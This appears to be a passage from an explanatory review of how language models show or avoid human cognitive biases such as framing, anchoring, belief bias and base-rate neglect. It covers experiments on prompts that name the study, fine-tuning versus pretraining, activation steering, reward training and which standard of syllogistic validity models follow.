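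In the main experiment, each model solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. Later in the same conversation, it read about a stranger who was told that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and who concluded that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The model rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this statement was, on scales from 1 to 7. People's median ratings were 3 or 4, GPT-4o's were 2, and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models condemned someone for using base rates just after doing so themselves.

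The charge applies less to these models than to people. In at least 99% of trials in the hospital experiment, the models answered that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that were true, anyone who had performed surgery would certainly be a doctor, whatever the base rates, so the man and the woman would be equally likely to be doctors and the stranger would be wrong. People thought that some nurses do perform surgery, and if so, the base rate still matters.

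This is a better defense of the low marks for accuracy than of the marks for fairness, where Claude gave the lowest possible score every time. Fine-tuning that discourages gender stereotypes could explain the fairness marks. People were milder toward similar claims about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, but the models were just as harsh.

The assumption that no nurse ever performs surgery is also an example of a more general difference between models and people. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on 11 questions about an effect with two possible causes. Most of the models followed the stated rules more strictly than people, who seemed to allow for causes that nobody had mentioned.

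### Anchoring and hindsight

An anchor can shift an estimate only if there is some doubt about the answer. In Jhang's anchoring test, models estimated 50 factual quantities after seeing the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed this number either to a random-number generator or to a reliable source. The anchoring index is 0 if the anchor had no effect and 1 if the estimates moved in full proportion to it. For example, if the true value is 100 and a model estimates 110 after seeing 150 and 100 after seeing 67, the index is about 0.12.

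With random anchors, Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.95, meaning its estimates moved almost as far as the anchors did, even though the prompt described the anchors as random. The index was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of the questions correctly for the planned tests, so their results are weak evidence of how they would respond when unsure.

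The models showed the opposite of human hindsight bias. They first rated how likely an outcome was. In a separate conversation, they were told that it had happened and asked to ignore this and rate its likelihood from the situation alone. People who know the outcome usually rate it too high, but GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated it slightly lower than they had the first time. Gemini's ratings fell by about 2 points at low effort and 4 at high effort.

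The models may have overcorrected. When Jhang removed the instruction to set the outcome aside, Claude's ratings rose by 3.9 points, but Gemini's ratings at high effort rose by only 0.9, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation. The situations also came from a public dataset that may have been in the models' training data.

### Recognizing the experiment

Familiar material can hide a bias as well as create the appearance of one. A model that remembers the solution to the Linda problem will get it right even if it would make the same error about a stranger. When a model does show the human pattern, there are at least three possible reasons, and they predict different things:

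- The model recalls the published result. The effect should then shrink when the details are new.
- The model acts out an effect it has read about. The effect should then appear when the prompt names the experiment, even if the details are new.
- The model has the bias. The effect should then appear with new details and no mention of an experiment.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), half of the prompts named the experiment, for example by telling the model that it was taking part in a study on anchoring bias. The other half presented the same task as routine work. Separately, half of the prompts used the textbook version and half used invented material with the same structure. For example, the disease threatening 600 people became a fictional logistics failure.

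The table shows results for gpt-oss-120b. Framing is the difference in the share of sure choices between prompts that describe gains and prompts that describe losses. Conformity is how often the model repeated an obviously wrong answer after five scripted participants had given it, as in the psychologist Solomon Asch's line-length experiments. Sunk cost is the extra tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent.

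| | Named, textbook | Named, invented | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 62 points | 79 points | 2 points | 2 points | about 50 points |
| Conformity | 83% | 39% | 0% | 0% | about 37% |
| Anchoring index | 0.00 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.95 | about 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | about 35 points |

The framing effect was larger than in people when the prompt named the experiment, and it almost disappeared when the prompt did not. Recall of the published result can't explain this, because the effect was at least as large for invented material. A better explanation is that the model was acting out the expected result. This also fits the conformity results, where the model sometimes stated the right answer and then wrote that it would follow the group.

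Recall mattered more for Llama 3.3 70B. When Bose named the conformity experiment and also described the model as warm and cooperative, it conformed 46% of the time on the textbook lines but only 4% on invented symbols. A researcher who used only the textbook lines could have reported a successful replication.

Anchoring depended on what the model knew rather than on the name. The model ignored anchors for familiar facts and almost copied them for invented quantities. Copying may be reasonable for an invented quantity, since the anchor was the only information available. People usually have some knowledge of the quantity and are partly swayed by the anchor. A fairer test would use quantities that a model knows only roughly.

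The framing result has weaknesses too. Without the name, the model chose the sure option almost every time in both versions, so the wording had little room to make a difference. A weak bias could have changed the model's probabilities without changing its choices, as Lampinen and colleagues found for content effects on easy problems. Bose also used only one textbook scenario and one invented scenario for each bias, and tested every bias except conformity on a single model.

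Naming an experiment may also act as an instruction, even if the model doesn't recognize the experiment. A model told that it is a participant in a conformity experiment could take this as a request to conform. Similarly, Yechiam and Tarabeih found that GPT-4o became more loss averse after reading about loss-averse people. Giving a task the wrong name, such as calling a conformity task a study of anchoring, could help separate recognition from instruction, but Bose has not yet tried this.

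### Which biases survive with new material?

Jhang's conjunction and base-rate problems were new and did not name a bias. The commercial models are therefore unlikely to have done well on them by recalling published solutions, although they could have learned a general method from similar problems. The conjunction errors of gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B are also hard to explain as repetition of a known experiment, and look more like the bias itself, whatever its origin.

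The newer models showed almost no status quo bias. Jhang wrote 32 everyday decisions and labeled one option in each as the current arrangement or the default. The commercial models rated the chance that a given option was better. Moving the label to the other option changed that rating by less than 1.5 points on average, while moving a well-informed adviser's recommendation changed it by 50 to 72 points. However, the prompts made the right answer fairly easy to see by stating that the label was random and that switching cost nothing.

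Framing did affect models' answers in a different kind of task. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios in which someone asks for advice about a treatment, an investment, a career move or a legal claim. They stated either the chance of a good outcome, such as 60%, or the equivalent chance of not getting it, 40%. They did not ask the models to take part in a psychology experiment. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

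The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33%. Only 0.6% of cases switched between yes and no. Most often, the answer was uncertain when the prompt gave the chance of success and no when it gave the chance of failure. At least 92% of the changes were toward caution in the failure version, so they were not random. In a smaller test with three of the models, answers differed 7% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 34% of the time when it changed.

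Here, describing failure made the models more cautious, as it often does with people. In the disease problem, describing losses makes people more willing to gamble. This difference may be one reason why the failure effect appeared without a named experiment when the disease effect did not, but the two studies also used different models and answer options.

In these scenarios, two users facing the same odds would get different advice because they phrased the question differently. There might be some reason for a model to react to the wording, since a person who mentions the failure rate may be hinting at doubts about the plan, but here that person is the one asking for advice. Zhang and colleagues did not give people the same scenarios, so it is unclear whether human advisers would be more consistent.

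The effect nearly disappeared when the prompt stated both probabilities. In the three-model test, recommendations then changed in 6.7% of cases, about as often as when a model answered the same question twice. Telling the models to work out the missing probability and base their advice on the underlying odds helped less, and 22.8% of recommendations still changed.

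## Where do the errors arise, in training and inside the network?

In the small models researchers have compared, a fine-tuned model's biases depend more on its base model than on the examples used to fine-tune it. Researchers don't yet know which features of the base model matter. Several models internally represent the difference between "valid" and "invalid" in much the same way as the difference between "true" and "false", which may help explain belief bias. Researchers can reduce the bias by altering a model's internal activity, but this sometimes damages other abilities.

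### Biases that appear after fine-tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with versions that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They tested belief bias and two biases in choice:

- The certainty effect is a tendency to overvalue outcomes that are certain. People often prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. Multiplying both chances by four shouldn't reverse anyone's preference.
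- The decoy effect is a shift in preference caused by adding an option that nobody should want. Suppose one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. Adding a phone that costs $438 and also has a rating of 60 makes people more likely to choose the $350 one.

The researchers wrote control and treatment questions for each bias. The score is the share of treatment questions on which the model chose a target answer, minus the share of control questions on which it did. For belief bias, the target was the correct answer. Belief and logic agreed in the treatment arguments, while the control arguments used invented words. A score of 0.50 therefore means the model was right 50 percentage points more often when belief could help.

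| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, instructions | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, instructions and human feedback | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

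All of these scores rose after fine-tuning, although two of the smaller increases were not statistically significant. The decoy effect was less consistent. In T5, it rose from −0.15 to 0.20 when the decoy favored the cheaper product, but fell from 0.02 to −0.18 when it favored the more expensive one. Flan-T5 already chose the expensive product nearly every time without a decoy, so a decoy could hardly make that choice more common.

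Fine-tuning may expose biases that the models already had, even though it appears to create them. A model that can't do a task can't show much bias on it, and GPT-3 chose the last option in almost every decoy question, whatever the options were. In the GPT-3 family, accuracy on the logic problems and belief bias rose together, perhaps because fine-tuning taught the models to answer the question.

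One result from Mistral supports this explanation. When the prompt included a few examples of how to answer, using unrelated choices, the base model's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the fine-tuned version's without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples, so the explanation may not cover them. But Lampinen and colleagues found content effects in other base models, so belief bias doesn't always need fine-tuning to appear.

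### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Three of the same researchers tried to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They used a method they call cross-tuning, in which two base models swap fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two datasets: Tulu-2, which consists largely of conversations with an assistant, and Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, for a total of 12 fine-tuned models.

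They scored every model on 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, and treated each model's scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space. Models tuned on Flan should be close together, whatever their base, if the fine-tuning data determined the biases, while all the OLMo models should be close together if the base model did.

To compare the two groupings, the researchers used the silhouette score. For each model it is

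(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to models in the same group and b is the average distance to models in the other group. An average near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and an average near 0 means no real grouping. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, grouping them by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014.

So the base model mattered more, but 0.104 is still a low score. Models with different bases were only about 12% farther apart, on average, than models with the same base. The individual scores, averaged over the three seeds, show why:

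| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Status quo bias | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

Framing and belief bias followed the base model closely. Loss aversion followed the fine-tuning data and appeared only after training on Tulu-2. Status quo bias followed neither, and much of its variation was random. The three OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 differed only in their random seed, but their status quo bias scores were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. A researcher who trained only one of them could have reported a bias in either direction.

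The title says that pretraining plants the biases, and there are several reasons to be careful about that conclusion:

- OLMo and T5 differ in more than their training text. T5 has a different architecture and learned to fill in gaps in text, not to predict the next token. Any of these differences could have caused the different biases.
- Both models are small and old, and one pair of base models can't show how common the pattern is.
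- To save money, the researchers trained a limited set of added weights instead of changing the whole network. Flan-T5, whose developers had changed all of its weights, scored 0.50 for belief bias on valid arguments, while the cheaper version averaged 0.10. The cheaper method may therefore understate what fine-tuning can do.
- Before fine-tuning, the two base models scored between −0.03 and 0.09 on the certainty effect and both kinds of belief bias. The researchers suggest that the base models had a latent bias that fine-tuning brought out, but they did not observe one directly.

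The near-zero scores may be weak evidence about bias, because the base models may not have understood the bias questions. The models scored 29% and 23% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%.

A second comparison avoids some of these problems. It used six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 or Mistral, which have similar architectures. Grouping the models by base model again worked better than grouping them by fine-tuning data, with a silhouette score of 0.096 compared with 0.014. But with three models on each base, there are only ten ways to split the six into equal groups, so even the best-scoring split would match the base models by chance one time in ten.

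Later work on Olmo 3, a newer model family with public releases from each stage of training, suggests that fine-tuning can matter a good deal. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) measured how these models choose between risky options. The conversational and reasoning versions of the 7-billion-weight model behaved differently despite the same pretraining. Later training on preferences and on rewards for checked answers had no systematic effect, so the difference most likely comes from the first round of fine-tuning, which uses examples. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that this first round roughly doubled the overall measure of bias for Olmo-3-7B, while the part classed as deep stayed close to its level after pretraining.

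### An experiment that could show inheritance

Even a perfect cross-tuning result would not show that human errors in the training text are the reason the base model matters. For that, researchers would have to change only the text. They could make three versions of one large collection:

- The original text.
- A version in which editors have corrected the fallacies but kept the topics, facts and style.
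- A version that keeps the fallacies but adds many valid arguments with false premises and false conclusions, such as the one about whales living on land, and correctly describes them as valid.

They would then train several networks on each version, fine-tune them all in the same way and give them new logic problems.

If networks pick up belief bias by copying fallacies in their training text, correcting those fallacies should reduce it. If they have instead learned that valid arguments nearly always have true conclusions, adding valid arguments with false conclusions should reduce it.

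The cross-tuning researchers considered pretraining one model design on different collections of text but called it costly and unrealistic. Smaller networks would cost less to train, but they might not learn to judge syllogisms at all. Finding the fallacies in the text is also difficult, because people would miss some and a language model doing the editing might have the bias under study.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment for cognitive biases, though some studies contain parts of it. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares networks trained on simple stories with networks trained on computer code, using five random seeds for each. This is the right kind of design, but the study measures how well the networks' internal activity matches human brain activity, not how well the networks reason.

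*Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) went further in removing human text and trained a model on arithmetic. The researchers gave it choices between gambles, or between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and used its internal activity to predict what people chose. The result shows that a network can hold information useful for predicting human choices without having read human prose. It doesn't show that the network would make those choices itself, because the researchers fitted the prediction formula to 90% of the human choices before testing it on the rest.

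The networks that Krestnikov trained on true and false mathematics probably come closest, but nothing in that experiment resembled believable and unbelievable conclusions.

### How a direction can stand for a concept

Researchers can also study the errors by looking at what happens inside a trained model. At each layer, the network represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. We can treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Points for similar inputs often lie close together, and a concept can correspond to a direction in this space.

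To find the direction for validity, a researcher can collect activations from many arguments and subtract one average from another:

validity direction = average activation when the model answers "valid" − average activation when it answers "invalid"

Moving the activation along this direction should make the answer "valid" more likely. The angle between two directions measures how closely related they are inside the network. Researchers usually report its cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If the cosine is 0.6, moving the activation along one direction also moves it 60% as far along the other. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions almost always have a cosine near 0.

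Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used this method on ten models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The models judged whether syllogisms were valid and, in a separate task, whether single statements such as "All evergreens are pines" were true. The researchers recorded activations just before each answer and grouped them by the model's answer, whether or not it was correct, to study what the model treated as valid or true.

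In the two models the researchers examined most closely, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine between the validity and plausibility directions was between 0.48 and 0.64. For comparison, they also measured the cosine between the validity direction and the directions for two unrelated tasks, one about harmlessness and the other about whether one category includes another. Those cosines were all between −0.17 and 0.17.

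### Does one direction change the other judgment?

Two directions can be similar without either affecting the model's answers, so Bertolazzi and colleagues changed the activations while the model was running. They added the plausibility direction when the model was about to answer "invalid", subtracted it when the model was about to answer "valid", and counted how many answers flipped.

In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where this flipped more than 75% of the answers in at least one of the two tasks. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the figure was around 50%. Conversely, the validity direction could change judgments about whether a statement was true. These effects appeared mostly in the later layers, and changes to early layers did almost nothing.

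This is good evidence that the two judgments rely partly on the same mechanism, but the shared part may not represent plausibility. "Valid" and "true" both mean yes, and late layers are close to the network's output, so the direction might partly represent a yes answer in general. The comparison tasks can't rule this out, because neither "harmless" nor the name of a category relation is a clear yes. A better comparison would be a yes-or-no task unrelated to logic or truth, such as judging whether a word contains the letter e.

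The models' behavior supports the researchers' explanation. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, content effects were larger when the two directions were more alike. When their cosine similarity was 0.1 higher, the content effect was about 6 points larger, though the plausible range was 1 to 10 points.

The alignment can't be the whole explanation. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the content effect shrank a lot, from 21 points to 1 in Qwen3-14B, but the two directions stayed about as similar. Perhaps written reasoning moves the activation so far toward the right answer that plausibility no longer shifts it enough to change the output. The activations formed more clearly separated groups when the models reasoned first, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it.

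Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test why the directions are aligned. They conjecture that valid arguments in text usually have true premises, so models are rarely trained on valid reasoning from false premises. If so, the network need not have copied anyone's fallacies. The third version of the text in the experiment described above would test the conjecture directly.

### Steering a model away from the bias

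Activation steering changes a model's answers by altering its activations while it runs, without retraining it. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, applied it to belief bias in these steps:

1. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms, covering every combination of valid or invalid and plausible or implausible.
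2. They trained simple classifiers to read validity and plausibility from the activations at each layer. These worked best about three-quarters of the way through the network, so the researchers steered there.
3. Using 2,400 of the syllogisms, they averaged the activations that led to correct answers and subtracted the average of those that led to wrong ones. The result is the steering vector.
4. When the model read a new syllogism, they added the vector to its activation at the last token of the prompt, multiplied by a strength α. They tried values of α from −3 to 3.

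The table shows results for five of the eight models, tested without examples in the prompt. The content effects here aren't comparable with those elsewhere, because the measure also includes any overall difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58% | 74% | 44 points | 6 points |
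| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 85% | 31 points | 14 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 83% | 8 points | 2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89% | 90% | 5 points | 1 point |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78% | 78% | 18 points | 18 points |

The researchers chose the steering strength that gave the highest ratio of accuracy to content effect, but this ratio can rise even when accuracy falls. When they put four solved examples in the prompt, steering reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 41% to 31%. The content effect fell by a slightly larger proportion, so the ratio still rose.

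Steering with the same α for every problem did not help Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 3B. A negative α generally made models more accurate on valid arguments and a positive α made them more accurate on invalid ones, so gains on one kind were offset by losses on the other. The researchers then chose the sign separately for each problem. Their method finds the training arguments whose activations are most similar to those of the new argument, checks whether most of them are valid, and sets the sign accordingly. Accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B rose from 78% to 93%, and its content effect fell to 4 points. Qwen 2.5 3B improved much less.

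This version of the method comes close to giving the model the answer, because it first predicts whether the argument is valid, using examples with known answers, and then pushes the model toward that prediction. It shows that the activations of Llama 3.2 3B contain information about validity that the model often fails to use, but it doesn't show that the model has become better at logic.

### Replacing the content with letters

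Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to make a model process an ordinary argument as if its terms were just letters. They paired each syllogism with an abstract version, so that "All flowers need water" became "All X need Y". They trained small networks, called Abstractors, to predict a suitable activation for an abstract version from the activation for the ordinary one.

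The model reads each new problem twice. On the first reading, the Abstractors predict the abstract activations for five or six layers in the middle part of the network. On the second, the software mixes these into the model's own activations, more strongly toward the end of the problem:

new activation = (1 − α) × original activation + α × predicted abstract activation

The researchers scored each model by multiplying its accuracy by one minus its belief bias, which is the gap in accuracy between easy and conflicting problems. A model with 90% accuracy and a 20-point gap would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Across six models with 7 to 14 billion weights, the average score in English rose from 58% to 97%. The Abstractors were trained only on English, but the average also rose from 48% to 86% in six other widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian, and from 52% to 68% in Bengali, Swahili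 and Telugu.

Fine-tuning on the same kind of problem worked about as well as steering. In a direct comparison on three models, it beat steering for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B but not for Mistral 7B. Asking these models to reason step by step helped much less, and barely helped Mistral.

The Abstractors seem to do more than remove content. Otherwise, steered models should be about as accurate on ordinary syllogisms as on syllogisms with letters, but in English they were 4% to 17% more accurate, in relative terms. This may be because the Abstractors learned to recognize valid arguments themselves. They were trained only on abstract examples that the model had answered correctly, and were taught to predict activations like those of arguments with the same validity and unlike those of arguments with the opposite validity. All the problems came from 24 logical forms, so the tests don't show whether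 steering would help with unfamiliar kinds of argument.

### What steering does to other abilities

An intervention that suppresses content could harm tasks where content matters. Valentino and colleagues first checked how well three steered models predicted ordinary text. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 2% to 9% in English. The largest increase was 12%, for Gemma 2 9B in Chinese.

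They then tried two other reasoning tests. ProntoQA requires deductions from several premises, and Rulebreakers tests whether a model detects when a formally correct inference conflicts with common knowledge.

| Model | ProntoQA before | ProntoQA after | Rulebreakers before | Rulebreakers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 54% | 40% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62% | 52% | 92% | 86% |
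| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54% | 56% | 88% | 88% |

Gemma became less biased on syllogisms but worse at another kind of deduction. It also did worse on problems where common sense should override a formal rule, which is a drawback for a model that has to understand everyday language.

Maraia and colleagues found a more predictable side effect. On a multilingual version of MMLU, stronger steering sharply reduced accuracy in factual subjects such as geography, biology and history. Accuracy in algebra and formal logic fell less. They suggest turning steering on only for tasks that need it, but a system would have to recognize those tasks. A question about a contract, for example, may require both formal logic and knowledge of what the words mean.

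Steering can reduce biases other than belief bias. *CogBias* used it to reduce biased responses by 26% to 32% in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The biases included anchoring and a preference for the first option in a list. Llama's other abilities hardly changed, but steering against biases in judgment lowered Qwen's scores on tests of other abilities by up to 19 points.

The directions in *CogBias* are harder to interpret than those for validity. *CogBias* found them by comparing prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut with prompts that warned against it. From the model's activations, a classifier could distinguish the two kinds of prompt 98% of the time, but it may have detected the wording of the advice rather than a bias. Separately trained networks have no common set of axes, so even the same concept would usually have unrelated directions in each. The average cosine of 0.01 between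 the two models' directions therefore doesn't show that they represent biases differently.

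## Does rewarding models for correct answers remove the biases?

Rewarding a model for correct answers can remove a bias if the bias produces wrong answers that a program can detect. Reasoning models, which developers train largely in this way, have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and some of them apply textbook logic more strictly than people do. There is much less evidence that they make better judgments when no program can check the answer.

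### How reward changes the probabilities

In pretraining, a network does best by giving each continuation the frequency it has among human writers. Reward for checked answers changes what counts as best. Write p(y) for the probability that the pretrained model gives to answer y, q(y) for the probability after reward training, and r(y) for the reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, so that the training doesn't spoil the model's other abilities. Training then tries to maximize

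Σ q(y) r(y) − β D(q‖p)

The first term is the average reward. The second is the divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones, multiplied by β, the strength of the penalty. The probabilities that maximize this are

q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all the answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. In words, multiply each old probability by the exponential of the reward over the penalty strength, then rescale.

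To see why this is the best choice, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the quantity being maximized, which becomes

β log Z − β D(q‖q*)

Z doesn't depend on q. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same, so the maximum is at q = q*.

Suppose again that 60% of writers endorse an invalid conclusion and 40% correctly reject it. A perfect predictor gives the right answer a probability of 40%, so greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely answer, is always wrong. With a reward of 1 and a penalty strength of 0.5, training multiplies the weight of the right answer by exp(2), or about 7.4. The weights become 0.4 × 7.4 = 2.96 for the right answer and 0.6 for the wrong one, so the right answer's probability rises to about 83% and greedy decoding always picks it.

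The result depends on the strength of the penalty and on where the model starts:

| Probability of the right answer before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 99.6% |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 0.0007% | 2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the penalty gets weaker, it matters less how often people got the answer right. Some developers use no penalty, and then the best strategy is to give all of the probability to right answers.

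Human text still matters, because a model can't earn a reward for an answer it never produces. The formula describes the best possible outcome, but training has to find right answers by trial and error. If the right answer has a probability of one in a million and the model makes 64 attempts at each problem, it will succeed on about one such problem in 16,000. Writing out the reasoning helps, because each step in a long argument can be fairly likely even if nobody has ever put those steps together.

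### When a bias costs nothing

Reward doesn't remove a bias that never leads to a wrong answer in training. Suppose a model trains on arguments in which logic and belief agree 95% of the time. A model that judged only by whether the conclusion was believable would already get 95% of the reward, so learning logic could add only the other 5%. If logic and belief conflicted in half of the arguments, judging by belief would get just 50% of the reward, and learning logic could add the other 50%.

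The check covers only the answer, so a bad argument for the right answer usually gets full reward too. Training with this reward therefore makes the model depend less on what people write and more on the check's standard.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

A program can check every step of a formal proof, so mathematics is a good place to see how far models can go beyond the text they learned from. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on October 6, 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, finding approximate solutions even slightly better than a standard method provides is NP-hard. This roughly means that no efficient algorithm can do it unless most experts are wrong about the limits of computation. The release included a version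 of the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for years. In messages that Aaronson quotes on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, Moshkovitz wrote that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test." A code here is a way of writing information redundantly so that a few spot checks can detect errors. If the construction is new, the model can't have copied it from earlier papers. Moshkovitz also complained that many citations were irrelevant and that the paper was impossible to read without AI help; a check for correctness doesn't measure how clearly a proof is explained.

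Many experts had been confident of the wrong answer to another famous problem, finding the exponent of matrix multiplication. The exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows as the tables get larger. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. OpenAI proved in November that it is exactly 9/4. A model that could only repeat expert opinion would probably have favored 2.

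In six papers dated December 4, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which have the same topology as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one such sphere, while the papers show that there are infinitely many.

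These proofs still draw a lot from human text, which supplied some of the tools but not the conclusion. Morrison (2026) points out in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that OpenAI gave two proofs, one of which follows a program that human mathematicians developed. That proof uses "lasagna modules," which Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. The other proof, the one in Lean, takes a different route.

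The results show that human text does not limit the inferences a model can make. They are weaker evidence about bias, because a published proof shows that a model found one valid chain of steps, but not how many invalid ones it produced along the way. The proofs also don't show how much of the ability came from reward, as opposed to larger models or more attempts at each problem.

### What does "all" mean?

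In everyday logic problems, it is less obvious what a checker should count as correct. Consider this syllogism:

> All hairy animals are mammals.
> All unicorns are hairy animals.
> Therefore, some unicorns are mammals.

Traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, accepts it. Modern logic, following the nineteenth-century mathematician George Boole, does not. They disagree about existential import, which is whether "all unicorns are hairy" implies that there are any unicorns. In traditional logic it does. In modern logic the sentence means only that if anything is a unicorn, it is hairy:

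∀x (Unicorn(x) → Hairy(x))

This is true if there are no unicorns, because nothing can then be a counterexample. But "some unicorns are mammals" says that at least one unicorn exists:

∃x (Unicorn(x) ∧ Mammal(x))

The premises could therefore be true and the conclusion false. In both kinds of logic, a valid argument can't have true premises and a false conclusion. The two differ only in what they take the premises to mean.

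Of the 24 forms of syllogism that are valid in traditional logic, only 15 are valid in modern logic. The other nine conclude that something exists without a premise establishing that it does. One of the nine is the problem about artists, bakers and chemists that Eisape and colleagues gave to people and models. From "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists," it follows that some chemists are not artists only if there are some bakers. A model that answered "nothing follows" would be right under modern logic but would be marked wrong on most tests of syllogisms.

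Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, tested which standard of validity models follow. They wrote 9,600 syllogisms, covering all 24 forms in English and Chinese. The subject of the conclusion was something real in half of them and something nonexistent in the rest. For the main results, the prompt first asked the model whether the terms referred to anything that exists, which may have drawn attention to the issue.

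All 24 forms are valid in traditional logic, so a model that always answers "valid" scores 100% by the traditional standard and 15/24, or 62.5%, by the modern one. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, got exactly these scores on the English problems because it answered "valid" every time, so its 100% doesn't show that it had learned Aristotle's logic.

Looking at the 15 forms and the 9 forms separately is more informative. The shares below are calculated from the accuracies Zang and colleagues report for English. The first column of results covers only things that exist.

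| Model | Accepted the 15 forms valid in both | Accepted the other 9, things that exist | Accepted the other 9, things that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 71% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 100% | 6% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 4% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 93% | 25% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 3% | 96% |
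| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 followed modern logic perfectly in both Chinese and English. It accepted every example of the 15 forms that are valid in modern logic and rejected every example of the other 9, so a general tendency to say yes or no can't explain its answers.

Llama 3.3 70B's results are harder to interpret because the test contained no syllogisms that traditional logic rejects. Zang and colleagues conclude that the Llama and Gemma models mostly follow traditional logic, but a model that was merely inclined to say "valid" would have given much the same answers. Including a few ordinary fallacies would have distinguished between these explanations.

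### Did the reasoning training cause the shift?

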